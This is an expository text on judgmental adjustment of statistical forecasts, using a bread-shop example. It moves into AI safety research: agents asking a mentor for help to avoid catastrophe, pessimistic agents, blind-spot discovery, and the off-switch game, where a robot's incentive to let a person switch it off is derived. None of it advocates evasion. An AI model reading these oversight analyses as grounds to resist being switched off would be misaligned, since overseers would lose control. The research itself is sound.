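Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts of product demand. The data came from four companies based in Britain: a national retailer, an international food company, a pharmaceutical company and a maker of cleaning products (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*). The researchers also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on meetings where managers approved changes to the forecasts.

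People often changed the forecasts. The food company's staff adjusted 91% of them. The retailer's four forecasters adjusted only about 8%, but they handled over 26,000 forecasts a week. Many changes were tiny. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tended to adjust more of the forecasts they discussed early, before they got tired.

Fildes and Goodwin measured accuracy by the average error as a percentage of actual demand. At the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced this error by 3.6 percentage points, but the effect varied greatly between kinds of adjustment. Large adjustments usually helped, while small ones made little difference or, as Fildes and colleagues found, often made forecasts worse.

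Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that forecasters make a large change only when they have good information about a coming event, because a senior manager may ask about it if it goes wrong. The size of a change therefore tends to reflect how good the reason for it is, and telling the same forecasters to make bigger changes wouldn't give them better reasons.

Downward changes also helped much more than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward changes at the three companies moved the forecast the wrong way. The researchers looked for evidence that forecasters had merely expected the effect of a promotion too early, but found none. They think the most likely cause is optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that if the companies had kept only the downward changes, the improvement would have been over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6.

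Measuring error as a percentage of demand may exaggerate that contrast, because it gives larger errors for forecasts that are too high than for forecasts that are too low. If the bread shop forecasts 100 loaves and sells 40, the error is 60 loaves, or 150% of demand. If it forecasts 40 and customers want 100, the error is also 60 loaves, but only 60% of demand. The count of changes in the wrong direction doesn't have this problem, so the evidence of optimism remains.

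The retailer's upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than demand itself. They might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 for this reason and still call the result a forecast. The bread shop would have the same problem if the shopkeeper ordered 110 loaves to avoid running out and somebody later judged the order as a prediction of demand.

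Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) found that forecasters tend to overestimate sales because they fail to separate sales forecasts from demand plans, as Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues report in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*. If a system accepts corrections, a designer who doesn't ask whether a number is a forecast or a plan may train the system on the wrong quantity.

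### What managers do after a bad correction

In *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016) tested whether a person who makes a bad correction makes a smaller one next time. They used monthly sales of 774 pharmaceutical products with complete records for 25 months, from a company whose 50 managers covered 37 countries.

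They scored each correction by comparing the change the person made with the change that would have been perfect:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{person's forecast} - \text{software's forecast}}{\text{actual sales} - \text{software's forecast}}$$

A perfect correction has a $\beta$ of 1. A negative $\beta$ means the person moved the forecast the wrong way. A correction leaves $|1-\beta|$ of the software's error, so it helps whenever $\beta$ is between 0 and 2. On the first day of the storm, the shopkeeper cuts the software's order from 100 loaves to 50, and customers want 40. Her $\beta$ is 50/60, or 0.83, which leaves a sixth of the software's error. An order of 20 loaves would have a $\beta$ of 1.33 and leave a third. When an event is large and the person has its direction right, a rough estimate of its size is enough to improve the forecast.

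Petropoulos and colleagues call a correction a *big loss* if it at least doubled the error, which happens when $\beta$ is below −1 or above 3. About a quarter of the corrections were big losses. The managers changed 98% of the software's forecasts, and only 49% of the changes improved accuracy. Overall, the changed forecasts were 2.1% worse than the software's.

The next table gives the results for the month after each kind of correction. The middle column is calculated from the counts that Petropoulos and colleagues report.

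| Previous month's correction | Share of next corrections that were big losses | Error after the next correction, compared with the software's |
|---|---|---|
| Big loss, wrong direction | 33% | 15.6% higher |
| Big loss, far too large | 33% | 11.8% higher |
| Anything else | 23% | 1.7% lower |

Petropoulos and colleagues found that managers who had forecast far too high were likely to make another large upward change the following month. They had expected managers to overreact to their latest error, lowering the next forecast if the last one had been too high and raising it if the last one had been too low.

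Petropoulos and colleagues conclude that managers probably acted on unreliable or misread information and kept acting on it after it had failed. Two more sensible explanations fit the evidence less well. Managers may prefer to forecast high because running out of a drug is worse than having too much of it, but that would produce steady, moderate increases rather than occasional huge changes in both directions. Or managers may have known about a real event and misjudged its date. The software had no information about the event, so its errors should have been unusually large when the event arrived. After two big losses in a row, the software's errors were smaller than usual.

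The table may overstate how much people react to a loss, because it pools all the products. If one manager always adds far too much, her big losses will follow one another even though she never responds to any of them. Sales of some products are also so predictable that almost any correction counts as a big loss. If the shop's software forecasts 100 loaves, the shopkeeper changes this to 90, and customers want 97, then $\beta$ is 3.3, although the correction adds only four loaves to the error.

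These results also complicate the finding about size. In the pharmaceutical data, small changes had almost no effect on average, and the largest quarter of changes made forecasts 7% worse. Most of that damage came from very large changes after big losses, which made forecasts 33% worse. Very large changes at other times had practically no effect. So a large correction is good evidence of outside information only when people need a strong reason to make it, and managers who change nearly every forecast don't seem to need one.

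### Reliable tips and doubtful ones

Researchers rarely know what information a company's forecasters had, but in a laboratory they can supply it. Lim and O'Connor (1996), in *Judgmental forecasting with time series and causal information*, studied how people adjust statistical forecasts when they also receive causal information that the statistical model lacks. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate than the best statistical models when this information was highly reliable, but adjusting brought no significant improvement when it was unreliable.

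A doubtful tip about a storm shows why. Suppose that storms follow only 30% of the tips, and that a storm cuts demand from 100 loaves to 40. We measure forecasts by their squared error, which counts large misses more heavily. If the shopkeeper ignores the tip, the average squared error is $0.3 \times 60^2 = 1{,}080$. If she treats the tip as certain and forecasts 40 loaves, the error rises to $0.7 \times 60^2 = 2{,}520$. She does best by subtracting 30% of 60, or 18 loaves, from her usual forecast, which lowers the error to 756. So even a doubtful tip can improve her forecast if she discounts it by about the right amount.

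Lim and O'Connor's participants used the information sensibly, but they stayed too close to their initial forecasts, even with practice. This finding and Meehl's seemingly opposite complaint can both be true, since people may make too many changes and still change too little when they have an excellent reason. Onkal-Atay and colleagues describe a similar pattern in research on series sometimes interrupted by special events. People changed the model's forecasts when these were reliable, and ignored them when they would have been a good starting point for an adjustment.

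Goodwin (2000) tested three simple ways to discourage people from making needless changes to statistical forecasts. Accuracy improved when people had to explicitly ask to change the forecast, and also when they had to record a reason for any change. Asking them for the size of the adjustment, such as "minus 50", instead of a new forecast was less successful.

The bread shop could easily adopt the first two. The order would go out at 100 unless the shopkeeper pressed a button, which would open a box for her reason. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

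### Leaving the number to the software

A correction combines two judgments: whether something unusual will happen and how much it will matter. Optimism and excessive caution mostly affect the second. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) studied a system in which the person flags the event and the algorithm estimates the size of its effect. In the bread shop, the shopkeeper would tick a "storm" box and the software would use the event term described earlier to calculate how many loaves to subtract.

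Besides removing her guess, this lets the software learn how much weight to give her reports without anybody having to rate her. It learns the average fall in demand on days when she ticked the box, including days when no storm came. If storms follow all her flags, it will learn to subtract 60 loaves. If they follow only 30%, it will learn to subtract 18, which is the best adjustment for a tip that reliable. If her flags have nothing to do with demand, it will learn to subtract almost nothing.

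The software also needs few examples to match a person who guesses badly. Suppose a storm's effect varies with a standard deviation of 10 loaves. Ignoring daily noise, if the software predicts the next storm's effect from the average of four past storms, its error has a standard deviation of about 11 loaves. With only one past storm, the figure is about 14. The shopkeeper's estimate before the first storm was good to within about 20 loaves.

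But before the first storm there is no record, so she has to supply a number. The same is true of a burst water main or anything else that has never happened to the shop. A flag also leaves out details. If she knows that tomorrow's storm will also close the road, she can't report that by ticking a box marked "storm", and the software will subtract the usual amount.

Another option is to let people supply numbers and then correct their habitual errors statistically. Fildes and colleagues developed models to remove the biases they had found. If the shopkeeper's upward changes usually turn out twice as large as they should be, with a $\beta$ of 2, the software could apply half of each. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that the right fraction will probably change over time. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) later analyzed a large set of data from diverse companies and also proposed a way to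 remove bias. Their results showed the limits of people's adjustments and the potential to remove systematic errors from them.

### Testing for outside information

Company or hospital records can show whether staff have information that the software lacks. Simply comparing their accuracy can give the wrong answer. Suppose an outcome depends on two quantities. An algorithm receives only the first and uses it precisely, while an expert sees both but notices only whether each is high or low. The algorithm may well be more accurate, even though the expert has information about the second quantity that no algorithm could extract from the first.

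Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that avoids this problem. Let $X$ be the algorithm's inputs, $Y$ the outcome and $\hat Y$ the person's prediction. The test starts from the hypothesis that the person adds nothing:

$$Y \perp \hat Y \mid X$$

The hypothesis is that, among cases with the same inputs $X$, the person's prediction is unrelated to the outcome. If the data contradict this, the person must be using something outside $X$.

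Suppose the shop's records contain two Mondays on which the software had identical inputs. On the first, the shopkeeper predicted 50 loaves and customers wanted 40. On the second, she predicted 100 and they wanted 105. Her total error was 15 loaves. Swapping her two predictions would raise it to 115. If she had only been guessing, a swap would be as likely to reduce the error as to increase it.

The full test finds many such pairs, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to swap the predictions, and calculates the total error of the shuffled record. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The share of shuffled records that do at least as well as the real one, with ties counted as half, is the probability that the person would have done so well by chance. The test doesn't require a model of how the person thinks. When exact matches are scarce, it can pair cases with nearly the same inputs, though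 this adds some risk of a false result. Alur and colleagues note that this works poorly with very many inputs, because close matches are then hard to find.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates the risk from nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

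| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors were correct less often than either rule, but they were cautious for good reason. Sending a bleeding patient home can be much worse than keeping a patient in hospital for an unnecessary night.

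Alur and colleagues then formed 1,000 pairs of patients whose nine characteristics were identical. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair would have changed nothing in 956 pairs, because either the decisions or the outcomes were the same for both patients. It would have caused more errors in 42 pairs and fewer in only two. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a thousand. The doctors were using information that the score lacked, even though a simple rule based on the score made more correct decisions than they did.

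For example, the score doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The patient's electronic record may not include this either, but a doctor can ask. The test doesn't identify which fact the doctors used or show how much combining their information with the score would improve decisions. The score also groups measurements into categories, so some of the doctors' advantage could have come from seeing the exact haemoglobin level, which a better algorithm could also use. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other definitions of the inputs.

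A more serious limitation is that the test assumes predictions don't affect outcomes. If patients received urgent treatment merely because they were in hospital, admitting them would help cause the outcome the doctor predicted. Alur and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem in the hospitals because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the treatment. In the bread shop the problem would be severe. If the shopkeeper orders 50 loaves on an ordinary day, a till that records only sales will show 50, and her prediction will look perfect.

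### Storm days and ordinary days

Evidence that people have outside information is compatible with evidence that they add noise, because the same person can do both. Suppose a two-day storm comes once a year, and the shopkeeper's orders reduce the total error over those two days from 102 loaves to 10. On the other 363 days, she adds or removes five loaves on a whim. If the software's forecast is right on average on those days, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10 loaves, each of her changes increases the average error by about one loaf. Over the year, these changes add about 350 loaves of error, nearly four times the 92 she removed during the storm.

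This helps explain why studies can reach such different conclusions. De Baets and Harvey (2023), in *Incorporating external factors into time series forecasts*, reviewed the research on judgment about external events and found that such judgment is generally flawed, inconsistent and open to various biases, though they thought these problems might be reducible. Lim and O'Connor's participants, by contrast, beat the best statistical models, but they had highly reliable information about causes. The bread-shop example suggests that much depends on how often people intervene without such information. If the shopkeeper changed the order only when she could name an event, she would keep nearly all the benefit of her information and avoid most of the noise.

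She also has to know what the software already includes. If the shop buys a weather feed and the software cuts tomorrow's order to 40 loaves because of the storm, subtracting another 50 will leave the shop with no bread. Her information is still accurate, but it is no longer outside the model. A screen that lists the events behind each forecast would prevent this mistake.

For rare events, it is hard to show statistically that someone's corrections deserve trust. Suppose the shop applies Alur and colleagues' test and matches each storm with a fine day that had the same inputs. Even if the shopkeeper were right every time, it would take four storms to bring the probability of her doing so by chance below 5%, or four years at one storm a year. A log of her reasons would be useful much sooner, since anyone can check the next day whether the storm came.

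## When should a system ask?

So far the shopkeeper has had to remember to tell the software about the storm. On a busy evening she may forget, and the software could prevent this by asking her before it sends the order. But every question takes time, so the designer has to decide on which evenings the software should ask.

Decision theorists call the benefit of a question its *value of information*. This is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, with the answer than without it:

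$$\text{VOI} = \sum_r P(r)\,\max_a E[U(a)\mid r]\;-\;\max_a E[U(a)]$$

Here $r$ is a possible answer, $a$ is an action, and $U(a)$ measures how well the action turns out. If the best action is the same after every answer, the value is zero.

For a rare event, a simpler rule is usually close enough. The system should ask when

$$p \times L \times q > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of the event, $L$ is the loss it would cause if the system carried on as usual, $q$ is the chance that asking produces an answer in time to prevent that loss, and $c$ is the cost of asking.

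We can measure all of this in loaves, counting a loaf wasted and a loaf short as equally bad. Suppose that a storm comes on 2% of days and leaves 60 loaves wasted or short, and that the shopkeeper gives a useful answer 90% of the time. The question is then worth $0.02 \times 60 \times 0.9$, or 1.08 loaves. If she values the minute it takes to answer at two loaves, the software shouldn't ask.

Now suppose that customers often stock up before a storm, and that after a jump in the afternoon's sales the chance of a storm is 30%. Asking then would save 16.2 loaves on average, so the software should ask. If such a jump precedes 90% of storms, it will happen on 6% of days. Over a year, asking every evening would save 394 loaves but take up time worth 730 loaves to her. Asking only after a jump would save 355 loaves and take up time worth 44.

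The simple rule leaves out false alarms. If the shopkeeper also reports a storm on 2% of the evenings when none is coming, the shop will run short on those days. On a typical evening, the expected loss from false alarms is 1.18 loaves, which is more than the 1.08 gained. The software would do better to ignore her answer, so it has no reason to ask. After a jump in sales, the expected loss is only 0.84 loaves, and the question is still worth about 15.

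A question is also less useful when the event is nearly certain. If the chance of a storm is 95%, the software should order 40 loaves without asking, because an answer could help only on the one day in twenty when the storm doesn't come.

### Why the model sees no reason to ask

Both formulas require a probability for the storm, and a model without a storm variable doesn't have one. In the shop's model, tomorrow's sales depend only on past sales and noise. The shopkeeper's answer about a storm changes neither, so the model's best order is the same whatever she says, and the calculated value of asking her is exactly zero.

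The software could put a value on a different question, "How many loaves will customers want tomorrow?", because its model does include that quantity. If daily noise has a standard deviation of 10 loaves, the average forecasting error is about 8, so a perfect answer would be worth about 8 loaves. But this value is the same every evening, so it gives the software no reason to ask tonight rather than any other night. The shopkeeper also couldn't give a perfect answer, because he or she can't predict ordinary fluctuations.

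In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2016) separates the benefit of becoming aware of a possibility from the benefit of finding out whether it is true. He shows that, apart from effects of scale, the two add up to a constant whatever choices are available, so the second must be smaller when the first is larger.

For example, the shop loses an average of 1.2 loaves a day to storms. Learning that storms are possible doesn't reduce this loss by itself, because the chance of a storm is only 2% and the shopkeeper would still order 100 loaves every evening. Reliable warnings would save all 1.2 loaves. Now suppose the bakery offers to take back unsold bread for a fee worth half a loaf a day. If she knows storms are possible, she will accept, which saves 0.7 loaves a day. Warnings would then save only the remaining 0.5.

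An outsider can calculate both benefits, but the software's own model values both at zero. More information can even do harm. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that people with correct beliefs about everything they are aware of may still misinterpret what they learn, and so do worse than if they had learned nothing. The shop's software makes a similar mistake when customers stock up before a storm and it responds by ordering extra bread.

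### Other reasons to ask

The model gives the system no reason to ask about storms, so the designer has to build one in. The simplest way is to have the system ask on a fixed schedule. The designer can calculate whether asking is worthwhile, which the software can't, and can include every kind of unusual event, because "Do you expect anything unusual tomorrow?" covers strikes and burst water mains as well as storms. If such events together affect 5% of days and each causes a loss of 50 loaves, the question is worth 2.25 loaves, just enough to justify asking it.

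A schedule can also depend on the stakes, which the model can often estimate. Before a holiday, the shop might order 300 loaves instead of 100. An event that cuts demand by the same percentage would then cause three times the loss, and the question would be worth 6.75 loaves. The software could therefore ask only before large orders, without estimating how likely such an event is.

An alarm based on residuals picks out particular evenings, but only after the first loss. Asking is then worth much more, because an unusual event may still be under way. If half of all alarms come from events that will continue the next day, and another day like the second day of the storm would waste 42 loaves, asking is worth about 19 loaves.

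Asking late is often good enough if a person can repair the damage, but the shop can't recover its stale bread. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid states an agent can't get out of by itself, as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. If the agent ends up in such a state anyway, it asks for help, and someone can put the object back. In simulated control tasks, the algorithm needed less training and fewer human interventions than existing methods.

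The designer could also reserve some probability for "something else". If forecasts missed by more than 40 loaves on seven days last year, 2% would be a reasonable reserve, and the size of those misses gives an estimate of the loss. The software can then calculate the value of asking a general question. But the reserve is the same every evening, so this amounts to asking on a fixed schedule unless the software can learn which evenings are more likely to bring surprises.

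Finally, the software can ask when its inputs are far from any it has received before. This can give a warning before the loss, and nobody has to name the event in advance. Researchers have also proved some of the strongest guarantees for this trigger.

### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

Many learning algorithms find good actions by trying everything, which is unacceptable if a mistake can't be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can instead ask a *mentor* what to do.

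In each of $T$ rounds, the agent receives an input, a list of $n$ numbers describing its situation. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the agent never observes this probability. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up. An action that is 99.9% safe, repeated daily for a year, leaves only a 69% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

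*Regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

Their central assumption is *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\big|\,\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\,\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

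Here $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe on input $x$, $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action on that input, and $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between inputs $x$ and $x'$. The constant $L$ limits how quickly advice becomes less safe with distance.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe if the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls to zero, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. Suppose the range of possible inputs is divided into 10,000 sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in any other. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it never asks about at least nine tenths of the sections, and there it can only guess between two actions. With $L = 1$, local generalisation keeps the average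 risk of catastrophe from a wrong guess down to 1 in 40,000. But the agent will guess wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary learning methods. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer, which keeps mistakes rare. In other rounds it picks a policy according to the weights, but it asks the mentor before acting if the mentor has never recommended the same action for a nearby input. This limits the harm from each mistake.

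If we leave out logarithms and constant factors, and keep inputs within a fixed range, the guarantees are

$$\text{regret} \lesssim T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{questions} \lesssim T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}$$

In the simplest case, $n = 1$, regret shrinks like one over the cube root of $T$. The number of questions keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

### When actions can't be undone

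A system can avoid catastrophe and still fail at its job, like a driverless car that never leaves the garage. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, therefore consider an agent that also has to earn rewards. Its actions affect which states it reaches later, some of these effects are permanent, and nobody resets it after a mistake.

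Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help can't tell which is which, and it can't try both. Some earlier research measured regret only in the states the agent reached. By that measure, an agent stuck with low reward has zero regret, because no action available to it is any better. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent in the same state, let each follow its own path, and compare their total rewards.

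They show that any algorithm with their general guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including functions that represent the chances of moving from one state to another. An agent with this guarantee therefore tends to reach much the same states as the mentor. Its total shortfall in reward is at most about $T$ times the regret in the catastrophe problem, which for the new algorithm shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The bounds on the shortfall and on the number of questions then grow at the same rate:

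$$T \times T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}} = T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the system asks a question therefore both approach zero, but how fast they do so depends heavily on how many numbers describe a state. The next table shows the bound on the number of questions, again without constants and other factors.

| Numbers describing a state | Share of the first million steps with a question | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
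|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |

The bound is so weak for ten numbers because the agent has to collect advice from every part of a ten-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also assume that the agent observes the whole state and can measure distances between states perfectly.

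A missing storm variable breaks this last assumption. The evening before a storm can have the same inputs as an ordinary evening, so the distance between them is zero and the distance rule does not trigger a question. Local generalisation would require the right order for one evening to be equally good on the other, but one needs 40 loaves and the other 100. Both papers also treat the mentor's action as a function of the agent's inputs, while the shopkeeper's order depends on what she sees in the sky. Even if a random question fell on the evening before a storm, the 2025 algorithm would use her answer only to update its weights and would still place the order it had already chosen.

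### An agent that assumes the worst

Some agents can decide when to defer without measuring distance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a Bayesian agent that gives a probability to every world in a very large collection, which can include every world a computer program could simulate. The agent takes the most likely worlds until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy with the best result in the worst of those worlds.

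To decide whether to defer, the agent picks one possible world and one possible description of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. It then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has described the event to it.

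The proof is simple in outline. For any such event, the collection includes a world identical to the true one except that all rewards stop forever once the event happens. Until then, the two worlds fit the evidence equally well, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent's worst-case calculation always includes the world where rewards stop, and causing the event looks worthless. The chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

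$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the probability that the agent initially gave to that world. If $w_E$ is one in a thousand, a $\beta$ of 99.999% limits the risk to 1%. A $\beta$ of 99% guarantees nothing.

Unlike Plaut and colleagues, Cohen and Hutter need no measure of similarity between situations. But they assume that the true world is in the agent's collection, and in general nobody can compute the agent's probabilities in a reasonable time. Their performance results also describe only long-run behavior, with no estimate of how long it takes to reach.

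The agent also might not ask before a storm. The worlds it considers possible include some where sales occasionally collapse, so it could learn that sales collapse on 2% of days. But if nothing in its history distinguishes those days beforehand, it couldn't tell when to defer. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the mentor's choices depend only on the history that the agent shares. The shopkeeper breaks this assumption when she looks out of the window. The agent would see small orders and low demand together in its records, and could wrongly conclude that small orders cause low demand.

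### Finding blind spots

Even if a system can't distinguish two situations, people can show it where this leads to mistakes. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving program trained in a simulator without ambulances. The program has no variable for an ambulance, so on a real road it keeps driving when it should pull over.

They call a simulated state a *blind spot* if the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent. One objection from a person therefore proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of approvals proves that it is safe. If each day independently has a 2% chance of a storm, there is a 36% chance that 50 evenings will pass without one, in which case the shopkeeper would approve the software's order every time.

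Ramakrishnan and colleagues collect two main kinds of feedback. With *corrections*, the agent acts and an expert stops it when it is about to do something unacceptable. With *demonstrations*, the expert does the task and the agent records where it would have acted differently. Several actions can be acceptable, so a difference may be harmless. In some tests, the expert therefore also reviewed the differences.

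A standard statistical method estimates how reliable these labels are and combines them into a single label for each state. A classifier then learns to predict blind spots in states that have no feedback. When the agent reaches a state that the classifier flags, it asks what to do.

They tested this on two simple video games, with a program standing in for the expert. In one, a bird has to fly between pipes. The "real" version has both copper and steel pipes, which look identical to the agent, and flying high near certain copper pipes carries a large penalty. The table gives the results with a lenient expert, one that objects only to the more serious mistakes.

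| How the agent decided when to ask | Steps with a question | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | 0% | −316 |
| Learned from demonstrations, with review | 5% | −373 |
| Learned from demonstrations, without review | 23% | −186 |
| Learned from corrections | 14% | −125 |
| Always asked | 100% | 13 |

With corrections, the agent closed more than half of the gap between never asking and always asking, although it asked on only one step in seven. With reviewed demonstrations, it did worse than if it had never asked. The expert flew low past copper pipes from the start, so the demonstrations never showed the bird flying high in the danger zone. The agent's early differences from the expert were harmless, and the review correctly marked them as acceptable. The agent then flew high without asking. Similarly, in the shop, demonstrations by an expert who always orders correctly before a storm would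 include no example of the software's mistake.

These experiments are old and used small games, but the method could prompt the shop's software to ask about storms even without a storm variable. If the shopkeeper corrects the order before several storms, the classifier could learn that corrections tend to follow a jump in afternoon sales. It would then flag other evenings after a jump, when asking is worth about 16 loaves. This works only because storms leave a trace in something the software already measures. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume such a trace, suggesting that a car without a variable for ambulances might still detect a vehicle's unusual size or colour. If storms leave no trace beforehand, the classifier can't tell ordinary evenings apart and can only flag all of them or none.

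A flag also doesn't identify what is missing. A later paper, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), uses human demonstrations to find features that people rely on and the agent lacks. It then trains a model of the agent's blind spots and uses that model to transfer control between the agent and a person. This avoided dangerous errors in two test domains.

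### The case against asking

The calculations above treat the burden of a question as fixed, but it rises when many questions arrive together. Suppose one manager answers for 200 shops, all using the jump in sales as their trigger. On an ordinary evening, about nine shops ask. Before a storm that covers the whole region, about 180 ask. At a minute each, the answers take three hours, but the orders go out in one hour, so two thirds of the shops that ask get no answer on the evening when they need it. Waymo's remote staff faced a similar surge of requests from robotaxis during a blackout. The shops' software could combine questions that come from the same area at the same time, so that one answer serves them all, but this fails if each shop has a different problem.

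Frequent questions can also make people careless. If the software asks every evening and storms come on 2% of days, the right answer is "no" 98% of the time, and the shopkeeper may start clicking "no" without thinking. Suppose this reduces her useful answers from 90% to 50%. Even before counting the time she spends answering, asking every evening would then save only 219 loaves a year, while asking on just the 22 evenings after a jump in sales would still save 355.

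Delay matters more for a car than for a shop. At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 140 metres in the ten seconds a person might take to understand a question and reply. The car therefore has to ask early or do something safe while it waits, and stopping in traffic may not be safe. The choice is easier for a shop if the bakery accepts a provisional order that the shopkeeper can change later in the evening.

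Sometimes the person doesn't know the answer either. If the shopkeeper hasn't looked at the forecast, the software may wrongly treat her "no" as good evidence that no storm is coming. After a jump in sales, a "no" from somebody who catches 90% of storms should lower the chance of a storm from 30% to about 4%. If she was only guessing, the chance should stay at 30%. A "don't know" button would help if she used it.

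People may also act safely without being able to recognise danger in somebody else's plan. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not notice that a machine's sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble on that sequence. A system may therefore be safer asking "What would you order?" than "Is this order all right?", although an order alone doesn't reveal the reason for it.

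Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, so asking cannot make up for a mentor who is often wrong. They recommend that any high-stakes application have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such person exists, they write, it may be better not to build the application.

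## Should a system act on a report its model cannot explain?

Suppose that the shop has now added a storm variable to its software. Storms come on 2% of days. The shopkeeper reports 90% of them the evening before, and she raises a false alarm before 5% of other days. When she types "storm", Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{report}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.27$$

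Her report makes a storm 13 times as likely as before, but it is still probably a false alarm, because storms are rare. The software should therefore still order 100 loaves, unless wasting a loaf is at least 2.7 times as bad as running one short, in which case it should order 40. If a neighbour who is equally reliable, and whose mistakes are independent of hers, also reports a storm, the probability rises to 87%, and the software should order 40 even if the two errors are equally bad. So the software can use her report and still, on a given evening, not follow her advice.

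Suppose a programmer has set the probability of a storm to zero, perhaps because the shop's records contain none. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, however many neighbours agree with her, so the software can only attribute the reports to human error. If it also learns how often she is wrong, it will count her correct warnings as false alarms. She types "storm" on 6.7% of evenings, so its estimate of her false-alarm rate will rise from 5% to 6.7%.

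Unlike a probability of zero, a tiny probability can rise with evidence. If the software initially gives a storm a one-in-a-million chance, five independent reports raise that to 65%.

Software with no storm variable is much like software that assigns storms zero probability. In either case, her warning can change the order only if the software follows her instruction over its own model's recommendation. This is called *deference*, and AI safety researchers have studied when a machine has a reason to defer.

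### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action and a person who can switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain how good the action is. It can act immediately, which has value $U$ for the person, or switch itself off, which has value zero. It can also announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

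A rational person who knows $U$ will stop the robot exactly when $U$ is negative. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

which is never below zero. Say the robot thinks that the action is worth 40 with a probability of 0.9 and −60 with a probability of 0.1. Acting immediately is worth 30 on average. Waiting is worth 36, because the person will prevent the loss. The robot gains by leaving the switch alone even though it is fairly confident in its plan.

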